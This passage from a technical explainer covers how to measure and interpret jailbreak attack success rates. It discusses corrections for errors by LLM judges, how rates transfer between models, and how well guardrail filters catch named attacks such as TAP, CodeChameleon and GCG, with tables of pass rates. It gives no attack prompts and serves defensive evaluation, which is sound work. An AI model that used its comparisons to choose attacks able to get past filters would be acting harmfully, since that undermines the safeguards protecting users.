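The team could also ignore the judge and use only the 100 human labels, reporting that 40 of 100 responses were harmful. The margin of error would be just under ±10 points, only slightly wider than with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses 500 additional judge verdicts.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when correcting the judge's errors beats using human labels alone. If judging is free and the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time when the true rate is near 50%. When the true rate is 1%, their condition implies a threshold slightly above 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, although one met it on an easier benchmark.

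Prediction-powered inference uses the same labels, but it takes the judge's rate on the unlabelled responses and subtracts the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate on the calibration set. In the example, this gives 42% − (42% − 40%) = 40%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when the calibration set is a random part of the same data. A tuned version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. The paper's variance formulas give the following margins for the example.

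| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 42% | ±4.3 points, ignoring judge error |
| 100 human labels alone | 40% | ±9.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 40% | ±9.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 40% | ±7.5 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 40% | ±6.6 points |

The advantage disappears if the team reuses the calibration set on a system with a different success rate. Suppose a new system has a true rate of 1% and the judge's TPR and FPR haven't changed. The judge will flag 10.8% of responses. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the two-point difference from the old calibration set and gives 8.8%, while Rogan–Gladen gives (0.108 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 1%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. For a single system with fresh labels drawn at random from its own responses, prediction-powered inference looks like the better choice.

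### When the correction makes things worse

The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's J. If TPR and FPR are equal, the measured ASR is the same whatever the value of α, so no formula can recover α. If they are close, the correction magnifies errors in its inputs. A one-point error in the measured ASR moves the corrected rate by 1.25 points when J is 0.8 and by 10 points when J is 0.1.

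The correction also assumes that TPR and FPR are the same in the calibration set and in the target data. This is a strong assumption, because a judge can recognise one model's harmful responses much more reliably than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a comparison can go wrong when this assumption fails. It compares two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, using other language models to mark their answers as correct or incorrect. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but one judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

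Without correction, that judge's scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. Rogan–Gladen with one shared calibration set widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Calibrating separately for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Tuned prediction-powered inference correctly showed Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true lead. On mathematics questions, where the two values of J were closer and the models almost tied, the shared correction still produced a false lead for Qwen.

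Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the difference is clearly not zero, sharing a calibration set is indefensible. If J is low for either model, a weaker claim is appropriate. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, as the mathematics example shows.

For attack success rates, the same caution applies when the attack or the guardrail changes. A judge built similarly to the guardrail may miss the harmful responses that the guardrail lets through, which would make the judge's TPR lower on the filtered system than on the model alone. A team that calibrated the judge before adding the guardrail and reused that calibration afterwards would then overestimate how much the guardrail helps.

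Recalibrating for every condition can require many labelled responses. Crayton's study applied a separate Rogan–Gladen correction to each of two prompts, using 48 labelled responses per condition. The scorer's uncorrected rates for the two prompts differed by 11.3 points. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from about −15 to +20, which was too wide to show whether the rates differed.

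### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the measured ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. Schwinn and colleagues use it, and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) recommends that papers report it beside the raw figure. It removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. The result equals TPR × α, so it is too low unless the judge catches every harmful response.

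Gao's data show how much this can matter. He took 596 responses from the set HarmBench used to validate its classifier, each labeled by three people, and treated the majority label as correct. He tested that classifier and three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. The general-purpose models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

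His published rates imply that 270 of the 596 responses, or 45%, were harmful. The remaining columns follow from the same rates.

| Judge | TPR | FPR | Measured ASR | ASR × precision | TPR − FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 44% | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 29% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 8% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 0.05 |

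The ASR for the same responses ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Multiplying by precision brings the classifier's figure close to the true 45%. The same step slightly lowers the other three judges' estimates, which are already too low, and Gao acknowledges that it can't correct for low recall. Dividing the product by TPR would complete the correction on this sample. On new data the bottom judge would still be almost useless, because with a J of 0.05, a one-point error in its ASR becomes an error of about 19 points in the corrected rate.

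Because precision falls as the base rate falls, a judge's precision on one test set is also a poor estimate of its precision on another. In the earlier 1% example the judge's precision is 32%, but on a balanced test set it would be 98%. Multiplying the 2.9% by 98% would barely change it.

Gao's results are weak evidence about the best judges now available. The general-purpose models he tested had about 3 to 7 billion parameters, he gave them all the same short, untuned instructions, and he left large commercial models for later work. The models may have missed some of the harm because of those instructions. The audit does show that high precision doesn't guarantee high recall, so a team using a small general-purpose model as a judge should check both.

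### Why one audit finds 98.65% agreement and another finds a coin flip

Schwinn and colleagues found dedicated classifiers much less accurate than Gao did. They ran five attacks, including plain repeated requests, on four open models with 100 HarmBench requests, and obtained 6,642 human labels. Measured against those labels, four judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance, though the paper gives the average as 57% in one place and 53% in another. One of the four, the HarmBench classifier, judged 90% of Gao's responses correctly, but its accuracy on plain requests in Schwinn's study was as low as 45% for one target model and 58% for another.

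A 2025–26 study of how adversarial suffixes transfer between models, by contrast, reported that its judge agreed with human labels 98.65% of the time.

Much of the gap can come from how the responses were chosen. Before showing any responses to people, Schwinn and colleagues scored them with a different judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, and kept only those it classified as harmful. They did this because most attempts end in an obvious refusal, and paying people to label thousands of refusals would have taught them little. But the filter removed nearly all the easy harmless cases. That judge had already misclassified every harmless response that remained, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. On responses that the other three judges had all got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%. For the main accuracy figures, they also balanced the sample to 2,746 responses, with equal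 numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of attack and model.

The same judge could produce both results. Suppose 97% of the responses in a test are clear cases that the judge and the human labellers always classify alike, and the other 3% are difficult ones on which they agree 55% of the time. Overall agreement is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.55, which is 98.65%. An audit of only the difficult responses would find 55% agreement. These proportions are invented, and the suffix study may have had a different mix, a better judge or easier responses. Still, high agreement on a sample full of refusals is weak evidence about recall, just as high overall accuracy is when the base rate is low.

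Crayton measured a milder version of the same effect using one scorer and one prompt. The scorer's precision was 0.667 on 81 responses from an audit weighted towards difficult cases and 0.958 on a representative sample, although the second figure is based on only 24 flagged responses.

Both kinds of audit are valid, but for different purposes. To correct a one-shot ASR, a team needs the judge's TPR and FPR over all the responses in the test, including refusals. The FPR from Schwinn and colleagues' sample would be far too high for that. Their audit also can't provide the first judge's TPR, because nobody labelled the responses that judge had marked as harmless. Their sample is more informative about best-of-K rates, where the judge scores thousands of attempts and the few it flags determine the result.

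Two problems make their figures hard to use even there. First, the paper reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, which is the reverse of what those counts give. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the first judge's reported successes were false. If the percentages are right, only about one in five were. The paper also describes the number of responses as falling from the lowest harm score to the highest, which supports the counts. Second, the labellers defined harm broadly, counting partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful and ignoring whether the information would work. A judge with a stricter definition would disagree with many of these labels even if it applied its own definition perfectly.

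### Judges that refuse to grade

Many judges are language models with their own safety training, and they sometimes refuse to grade a response. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) recorded these refusals separately in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of several safeguards around one model. Their judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses.

That is only 3%, but the refusals were concentrated where attacks had worked. Of the 240, 197 came from the study's most successful attack, and a second judge from another developer counted 152 of those 197 as successes. Treating every refusal to grade as a failed attack would have lowered the measured ASR by 7 to 9 points for most configurations in the study. With no safeguard, for example, the ASR was 74% after the second judge graded the cases the first had refused. It would have been 66% if every refusal counted as a failure and 75% if every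 refusal counted as a success.

Counting the judge's refusals to grade as failed attacks would also have made the most effective safeguard look less useful than it was. That safeguard, a guard model that screened prompts and responses, blocked almost everything before the judge saw it. The judge never refused to grade a response in that configuration, so its ASR would have stayed at 3% while the unprotected model's fell. A team can avoid this by recording the judge's refusals as a separate outcome, reporting the ASR with all of them counted as failures and with all counted as successes, and sending the ungraded responses to another judge or a person.

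Adding a second judge doesn't remove all the errors. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the second judge on 77% of those that the first had refused to grade. Against these human labels, the automated verdicts had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69. The sample contained a disproportionate number of difficult responses, including 341 on which five repeated verdicts from the first judge had disagreed, so these two figures shouldn't be used in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the rate for the whole study.

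Although the first judge ran at a temperature of zero, it changed its verdict on identical input in 4.7% of 6,474 repeated pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore took the majority of five verdicts for each distinct response, which reduces random variation but leaves any consistent bias in place. When they replaced the judge's verdicts with the human labels where available, the measured ASR rose by between 0 and 6 points, depending on the safeguard. Errors of that size are too small to explain the guard model's reduction from 74% to 3%, but most of the other safeguards differed from the unprotected model by only a point or two.

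## Whether a published rate carries over to another model or a filtered system

Even a well-reported rate, corrected for the judge's errors, describes only the system tested in the paper. The team reading it usually has a different model, extra filters or both. These changes affect different steps between the prompt and a harmful output, so it helps to examine each step separately.

### Three steps to a successful attack

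An attack gets harmful text out of a filtered system only if the prompt passes the input filter, the model complies and the output filter misses the response. In probabilities,

filtered ASR = P(pass) × P(comply | pass) × P(miss | pass and comply)

The vertical bar means "given that". The second term covers only prompts that passed the input filter, and the third covers only harmful responses to those prompts. Changing the model mainly changes the second term, while adding filters changes the first and third. But a new model may also change the third term, the output filter's miss rate, by wording its harmful answers differently.

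The formula is exact, but published figures rarely match its terms. A paper about a model normally gives the compliance rate over all attack prompts, including those an input filter would have stopped. A paper about a filter gives the pass rate over all prompts, including those the model would have refused.

Suppose a model without filters complies with 60% of attack prompts, an input filter passes 30% of the same prompts, and an output filter misses half of the harmful responses that reach it. If the model also complies with 60% of the prompts that pass the input filter, the filtered system's ASR is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, or 9%.

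That independence is an assumption, and the three figures can't confirm it. The model might comply with every prompt that passes the filter, in which case 30% of prompts reach the output filter as harmful responses and the ASR is 15%. Or it might refuse all of them, since it refuses 40% of prompts and only 30% pass. The ASR is then zero. Writing a for the input pass rate, c for the compliance rate over all prompts and m for the output miss rate, the limits are

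max(0, a + c − 1) × m ≤ filtered ASR ≤ min(a, c) × m

The true figure could be above or below 9%. The filter and the model may both reject crudely worded requests, so the prompts that pass the filter are also the ones the model tends to answer, which raises the figure. An elaborately disguised request may pass the filter but leave the model unable to give a useful answer, which lowers it.

The 15% limit also depends on which responses the output miss rate of 0.5 was measured on. The limit holds if they were harmful responses to prompts that had already passed the input filter. If they were all of the model's harmful responses, the output filter misses harmful responses to 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of the prompts. Those could be the same 30% that pass the input filter, so the upper limit doubles to 30%.

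The limits are much closer together when one of the rates is near 0 or 1. With a compliance rate of 95% and the other figures unchanged, the filtered ASR must be between 12.5% and 15%. A team that knows only two or three separate rates should work out the limits before multiplying the rates, because the limits show whether the independence assumption matters.

### Rerunning an attack on a different model

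Published attack success rates reproduce fairly well when the model, benchmark and judge stay the same. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published attacks into working code, then ran each one on the model and benchmark from its original paper, with the original judge where feasible. The new rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points and averaged 5.7 points in absolute size.

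The tiny average gap slightly overstates the agreement, because the agents got another try at the code when an attack fell more than ten points short of its published rate, but not when it exceeded that rate. Without those second tries, the average would have been a point or two lower. That is still good agreement, and it suggests that most of these papers reported what their attacks did on the models they tested.

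Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and the same judge throughout. The average success rate was 79% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 75% on GPT-4o, about 30% on GPT-5.1 and 9% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. One attack succeeded on every request against Qwen3-14B, on 94% of requests against GPT-5.1 and on none against GPT-OSS-120B.

A team can't simply scale a published rate up or down to suit its own model, because models differ in more than how often they refuse. GPT-OSS-120B's average is roughly an eighth of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but half of the attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, while one reached 82% and another 51%. GPT-5.1 had a similar pattern, with six attacks at zero and one at 94%. An average over many attacks is a poor guide to any one of them, which matters because an attacker needs only one that works.

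The ranking of attacks didn't carry over either. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts in response to the model's answers had an average success rate of about 72%, compared with 45% for attacks that try many candidate prompts. On GPT-5.1, the first group averaged 27% and the second 51%.

### Reusing prompts from another model

In those tests, each attack ran from scratch on each model and could adapt to it where its method allowed. Other published rates come from replaying prompts that an attacker developed elsewhere. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied this kind of transfer in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025, later revised). On each of four open models, they generated 100 adversarial suffixes for each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000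 combinations per model.

Even within a single model, success depended heavily on the request and the suffix. Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes. Some suffixes also worked on many requests, and a suffix could succeed on other requests even if it failed on its original one. Suffixes often transferred between requests on Qwen 2.5 3B, but much less often on Llama 3.2 1B.

Suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen more often than from Qwen to Llama 3.2, where successes were very rare. A single transfer rate for the two models would therefore be misleading.

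Ball and colleagues found that a suffix worked better on requests closer in meaning to its original one, but this similarity explained less than 5% of the variation in outcomes on every model. Their statistical model explained between 61% and 79% once it also allowed for differences between individual requests and suffixes. A team therefore can't argue that a rate will carry over because its own harmful requests look like the benchmark's. This is another reason to be cautious about reweighting rates by category.

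These are small models by current standards, and all the suffixes came from one search method, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a different suffix attack and tested more target models. The table gives its results for suffixes from three ordinary open models, first on the model that produced each suffix and then on others.

| Source of the suffixes | ASR on the source model | Average on four other open models | Average on three commercial models |
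|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89% | 10% | 10% |
| Vicuna 13B | 81% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 21% | 15% |

The suffixes from Llama 3 transferred best, even though they have the lowest rate in the first column. The averages also cover a wide range of results. Vicuna's suffixes had an ASR of 48% on one of the four open models and no more than 10% on the other three. The rate on the source model alone gives very little basis for guessing the rate on another model.

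### Fine-tuned versions of the same model

Many companies fine-tune an open model, meaning they train it further for their own purpose. Their model is then a modified version of the one in the paper.

Du and colleagues report almost no transfer between three open models and their fine-tuned versions. Suffixes from the original models had a high ASR on those models but an ASR of zero on the fine-tuned versions. Suffixes from the fine-tuned versions sometimes had a limited effect on the originals.

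This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the fine-tuning was a defence. It was meant to disrupt the search for adversarial suffixes and to steer any that still worked towards containing recognisable strings, so that the operator could trace them. Du and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced harmful output and could not be traced in this way. One attack got harmful output from the fine-tuned models on 91 requests, or about 30% of the 300 it apparently tried. A team worried about what its users see would have counted all 91, but the reported ASR is zero because all 91 suffixes were traceable.

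The definition probably matters less for suffixes from the original models, since there was no reason for them to contain the tracing strings. The drop to zero when suffixes are transferred from the original models to the fine-tuned ones may well be real, but the fine-tuning method was designed to produce it. A company that trains a model on its customer-service conversations has no such aim, and its fine-tuned model may respond to suffixes much as the original did.

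Evidence on ordinary fine-tuning suggests more transfer. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested five fine-tuned versions of each of several open models and found that jailbreak prompts from the pretrained model they were built on transferred to them significantly better than prompts from unrelated models. The most relevant published results for a fine-tuned product are therefore those on its underlying model, though they don't give a rate for the product itself.

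### Adding filters

An attack success rate may be higher or lower on a different model. Adding a filter to the same model can't raise the rate for a fixed set of attacks, because a filter blocks text but doesn't make the model more compliant. How much the filter lowers the rate depends on the attacks.

Xin and colleagues combined several benchmarks and removed requests that overlapped in meaning, which left 417 harmful requests. They matched each with a harmless request on the same topic. They then ran ten attacks, though not every attack on every model, and put the resulting prompts and responses through six filters. Besides the ordinary ASR, which ignores the filters, they report a pass rate, the share of the 417 harmful requests for which a filter flagged neither the attack prompt nor the model's response.

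A request can pass the filters even when the attack fails. If the model refuses, the output filter should let the refusal through, and the request counts towards the pass rate. The clearest example is the DeepInception attack on Qwen 2.5 7B, which had an ASR of zero although 27% of its requests passed OpenAI's moderation filter.

The two rates together limit the filtered ASR. If s is the ASR without filters and p is the pass rate over the same requests, the share that both succeeded and passed is between max(0, s + p − 1) and min(s, p). The last column of the table applies these bounds to the moderation filter, assuming the judge's verdicts are correct.

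| Target model and attack | ASR without filters | Pass rate, OpenAI moderation | Pass rate, Llama Guard | Pass rate, o3 | Possible ASR with OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Adaptive | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TAP | 98% | 28% | 9% | 1% | 26–28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CodeChameleon | 44% | 56% | 20% | 0% | 0–44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepInception | 0% | 27% | 12% | 1% | 0% |
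| Vicuna 7B, ReNeLLM | 85% | 35% | 5% | 0% | 20–35% |
| Vicuna 7B, CodeChameleon | 12% | 81% | 45% | 0% | 0–12% |
| GPT-4o, CodeChameleon | 71% | 41% | 13% | 2% | 12–41% |
| GPT-4o, Crescendo | 43% | 23% | 4% | 1% | 0–23% |

The first two rows have almost the same ASR without filters, but the moderation filter stopped every Adaptive prompt and let more than a quarter of the TAP attacks through. A team that knew only the 99% and 98% figures could not have predicted this. When the ASR without filters is close to 100%, as it is for TAP, the pass rate nearly equals the filtered ASR. For CodeChameleon on Qwen, the two published rates are consistent with the filter stopping all, some or none of the attacks that succeed without it.

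A few other entries in the published tables can't be right. For an attack called PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, the moderation filter is listed as flagging 57% of the prompts, but the pass rate is listed as 50%, and the two add up to more than 100%. The rows above contain no such contradictions.

Xin and colleagues observe that Llama models, which had relatively low ASRs, tended to have higher pass rates. They suggest that attacks that succeed on these models are harder to detect. But a model that refuses more often also produces more harmless responses for the output filter to pass, which alone would raise the pass rate. Telling these explanations apart would require detection rates for successful attacks only, which the paper shows only for Mistral 7B.

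They conclude more broadly that filters are effective and that earlier work may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. The table largely supports this for these attacks. The best-performing filter was o3, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, which let through no more than 2% in any row. It took about seven seconds per sample in a separate timing test, so it may be too slow for a product that has to check every message.

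Low pass rates don't show that a filter is usable, however, because a filter that blocks everything will stop every attack. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, also had pass rates near zero against most of the attacks, but when Xin and colleagues gave it the original requests with no attack applied, it flagged all of them, harmful and harmless. Llama Guard caught 96% of the plain harmful requests and flagged 6% of the harmless ones, while o3 caught 99% and flagged 14%. The harmless requests shared topics with the harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms.

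Xin and colleagues also ran the attacks as published, without adapting them to the filters, and their query budget was too small for large numbers of attempts. An attacker who noticed a filter blocking a prompt could change the prompt. The pass rates therefore describe attackers who reuse published methods, and more determined attackers would probably do better.

### When somebody measures the filtered rate

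An evaluation can avoid the problem of counting refusals by reporting the ASR with the filter in place instead of a pass rate. Du and colleagues did this when they compared their own defence with existing ones. They ran five attacks on three models, with 100 requests each. The average ASR was 53% with no defence and 26% when Llama Guard checked the prompts, so about half of the successes remained.

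The individual results show why halving a published ASR would not reliably predict the rate with Llama Guard. Each cell gives the ASR without a filter, the ASR with Llama Guard checking the prompts and, in brackets, the share of successes that remained.

| Attack | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% → 10% (36%) | 7% → 2% (29%) | 71% → 25% (35%) |
| JSAA | 94% → 37% (39%) | 85% → 52% (61%) | 77% → 32% (42%) |
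| AutoDAN | 61% → 38% (62%) | 29% → 23% (79%) | 49% → 33% (67%) |

Halving the unfiltered rate predicts an ASR of about 14% for AutoDAN on Llama 3, where the measured ASR was 23%, and about 35% for GCG on Vicuna, where it was 25%. The share of successes that remained after filtering varied less across models for the same attack than across attacks, which makes sense for a filter whose only input is the prompt. Some of these shares are rough because they are based on very few successes, such as the seven for GCG on Llama 3.

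If a team uses the same filter as a study, the share of a particular attack's successes that remained with the filter on may be a reasonable first guess for that attack on another model. An average over all attacks is a worse guess because it depends on which attacks the researchers included.

The choice of filter made an even larger difference. When another guard model, WildGuard, checked the prompts, the average ASR fell from 53% to below 1%. Du and colleagues don't give WildGuard's false-alarm rate on harmless requests alongside this figure. As the Prompt Guard example shows, that rate would be needed before calling WildGuard the better choice.

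They also tested Llama Guard on the model's responses, where it reduced the average ASR to 25%, but they didn't test it on prompts and responses together. Applying the same kind of limits to each of the fifteen pairings of attack and model gives an average ASR between about 3% and 23% for both checks together. If the two checks tend to miss the same attacks, the second adds little. Only a test of the whole system can show where in that range the actual rate falls.

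### Comparing benchmark results with deployment

The studies so far compare one test with another, but operators would most like to know whether systems with high benchmark rates also suffer more successful attacks in use. Kaur lists three conditions for this inference. The test has to be large enough to detect the difference that matters, its inputs have to represent what the deployed system will receive, and good results have to reflect a general property of the system rather than familiarity with particular prompts. Adding requests to a benchmark helps only with the first condition.

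No published study appears to compare jailbreak ASRs with the rate of successful attacks on deployed systems. Such a study would be hard to do because the operator would have to find the attacks that got past its own filters and be willing to publish the rate.

The closest evidence concerns misbehaviour in general. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested two ways of forecasting how OpenAI's GPT-5 models would behave after release. One used what the company calls Challenging Prompts, which are prompts from real traffic that had previously caused misbehaviour. The other, deployment simulation, took ordinary conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. The researchers then compared both forecasts with the models' behaviour in actual traffic.

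The researchers looked at cases in which the frequency of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about what guessing would achieve, while deployment simulation was right in 12. With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Challenging Prompts' success rate is wide, from about 25% to 81%. The researchers also work at OpenAI and were testing their own method. Still, the prompts that did badly came from OpenAI's own users, and the company had chosen them because they caused trouble.

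Deployment simulation had difficulty predicting the actual frequencies too, even though it used the company's own traffic to forecast from one version of its product to the next. For GPT-5.4, it beat Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. But across all 20 categories of misbehaviour, its average score was no better than that of a forecast that assumed no change. In the worst case, one kind of misbehaviour occurred about 35 times per 100,000 replies, against a forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how each handled tools, and fewer to changes in what users asked.

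None of this measures jailbreaks. The conversations came from ordinary ChatGPT use and left out business accounts and the API, which developers use to connect their own software to the models. People who attack a system deliberately may copy published methods, so a jailbreak benchmark may represent them better than Challenging Prompts represented ordinary users. Until someone tests this, we won't know how well the benchmark predicts real attacks.

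Outsiders can try the simulation method without a company's logs. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes taking about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and having five of its models rewrite the final reply. It then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with its estimates from production. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts based on WildChat were weaker than those based on recent traffic but still informative. A team launching its first product has no traffic of its own to replay, so it could start with WildChat.

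### What to do with a published rate

A published attack success rate can't be used to predict the rate for a system with a different model and its own filters. An attack's success rate against the model itself can go from 0% to 100% when the model changes, and the filters can stop nearly all attempts at one attack but few at another. The published rate alone can't support a claim that a system is safe, or that it is safer than another one.

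A published rate is more useful when only the filters are new. If the model, its settings and the number of attempts match those in the paper, the rate is roughly a ceiling for the same attack prompts, give or take the several points by which the replications differed. The ceiling doesn't apply if the model is different, if the attacker revises the prompts, or if the product's system prompt changes how the model responds.

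Published rates are most useful for deciding what to test. An attack that worked on somebody else's system might work on yours, and trying it usually takes less work than inventing a new one. It helps to check the filter pass rate as well as the ASR, because an attack may have a low ASR only because of the model in the study. CodeChameleon succeeded on 12% of requests against Vicuna 7B, but 81% of the requests passed OpenAI's moderation filter, and the same attack succeeded 71% of the time on GPT-4o without filters. A high pass rate points to a weakness in the filter that could become serious when the company upgrades to a more capable model.

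A team comparing two candidate systems should also prefer attacks whose success rates differ between weak and strong systems. In an example with invented rates, Kaur supposes that an attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe system and 10% on a safe one. If it fails once, the odds that the system is the safe one rise ninefold, because the attack fails 90% of the time on the safe system and 10% on the unsafe one. If it instead succeeds 85% of the time on the safe system, a failure raises the odds by only half. A 90% success rate on one model doesn't show how well an attack separates safe systems from unsafe ones, so results across several models, like those in *Jailbreak Foundry*, are much more helpful for choosing attacks.

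Testing only the highest-ranked attack from a paper is risky, because rankings can change with the evaluation procedure, as Nguyen and colleagues found. Fang and colleagues recommend a small but varied set of attacks. Half of their 30 attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B, so a team that chose only from that half would have missed the one that succeeded on 82% of requests.

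## Measuring a classifier's error rates on a labelled test set

Published rates can suggest which attacks to try. To measure its classifier's miss rate and false-alarm rate, a team has to run the classifier on items with known correct labels. The arithmetic is simple, and most misleading results come from how the team chose or labelled the items.

### Turning the policy into a labelling rule

A usage policy usually leaves plenty of borderline cases, but a labelling rule has to be specific enough for two people to give the same text the same label. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* has a good example. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran this comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the models tested. Its labelling rule distinguishes requests for harmful content, messages that themselves contain harmful content, and benign mentions,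 which raise a sensitive topic for a purpose such as education, news or prevention. Only benign mentions count as safe. In the rule's examples, asking for somebody's home address from their phone number is a violation, but asking how to protect children from online predators is not.

The labelling rule also has to specify whether the prompt or the response is being labelled. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define a miss for a prompt filter as accepting a malicious request, and a miss for a response filter as failing to detect harmful content in a response. If the model refuses a malicious request, the prompt is harmful but the response is harmless, so a team that screens both needs separate labels for each.

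Sometimes the right label depends on the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), vetted security researchers can get help with some work that the company blocks for everyone else. Blocking the same conversation can be correct for one account and a false alarm for another, so labellers need to know which kind of account it came from.

### Collecting harmful items

Harmful items can come from past incidents, experts and public test sets, and each source has its own bias. Past incidents are biased by how the team found them. If the current classifier flagged them, it will catch close to 100% of them in the test, and if they came from complaints about harmful text it let through, it will catch close to none.

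The same problem affects comparisons between an old system and a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses adversarial prompts from attacker models that were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Without their classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol safely refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts and the newer Astra safely refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns that older models are expected to score low on prompts made this way, so the gap probably overstates the improvement. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, which is a sensible check on whether the improvement generalises, but the published table doesn't report that half separately.

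Experts can write items for harms that haven't happened yet, but they tend to cover the harms they find easiest to imagine. Public sets are large and let a team compare its results with other people's, but the classifier's developer may have trained on them. The team should report a separate miss rate for each source, because a pooled rate depends on how many items each source contributes. Recording each item's author, date, category, language and the template or incident it came from also helps.

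### Drawing harmless items from traffic

A team can get the most useful harmless test items by sampling its own traffic at random, because those are the requests the classifier will see. Nearly all of that traffic is harmless, so the team can estimate the false-alarm rate by reading only the requests the classifier flags. Suppose the classifier flags 110 of 10,000 sampled requests, and reviewers find that 9 of the 110 are harmful. The other 101 are false alarms, and dividing by the roughly 9,990 harmless requests in the sample gives a rate of 1.0%. A few harmful requests among those that passed would barely change the denominator.

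Reading the flagged requests matters more when a classifier raises fewer false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the sample would contain about ten false alarms, and counting the nine correct flags as mistakes would nearly double the measured rate.

A random sample will contain few harmless requests that look harmful, but test sets for over-blocking supply them. XSTest has 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe requests, along with 200 unsafe prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, another such set, through their system and counted a false refusal whenever the user failed to get an answer, whether a safeguard or the model was responsible. The model alone refused 16%. Adding a guard model raised this to 35%, and adding a system prompt that encouraged refusals raised it to 86%. Without testing the model alone, a team could have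 attributed the whole 35% to the guard model.

Scores on such sets are useful for comparing classifiers and finding topics they handle badly. They are a poor guide to the false-alarm rate in ordinary traffic, where most requests are much easier to classify.

Summary scores can also mislead. Artificial Analysis ranks guardrail models by their average F1 score on XSTest and two other test sets. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, one of the other two sets, are toxic, while 44% of XSTest's prompts are unsafe. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. The company also publishes the two error rates separately, and those are the figures to use.

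### Labelling twice

Two people should label each item without seeing each other's answer or the classifier's score. A third, ideally whoever is responsible for the policy, can settle the disagreements. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the labellers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each labeller used each label. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reports a kappa of 0.89 for 145 new prompts, of which 135 were harmful. Because most of the prompts were harmful, two labellers would agree on about 87% of them by chance. If the labellers chose only between harmful and harmless, a kappa of 0.89 means they disagreed on about two prompts.

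The rule can be wrong for a particular product even when agreement is high. One of Young's examples of a hard prompt is the question of which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. A company that sells security training would want its classifier to let that question through.

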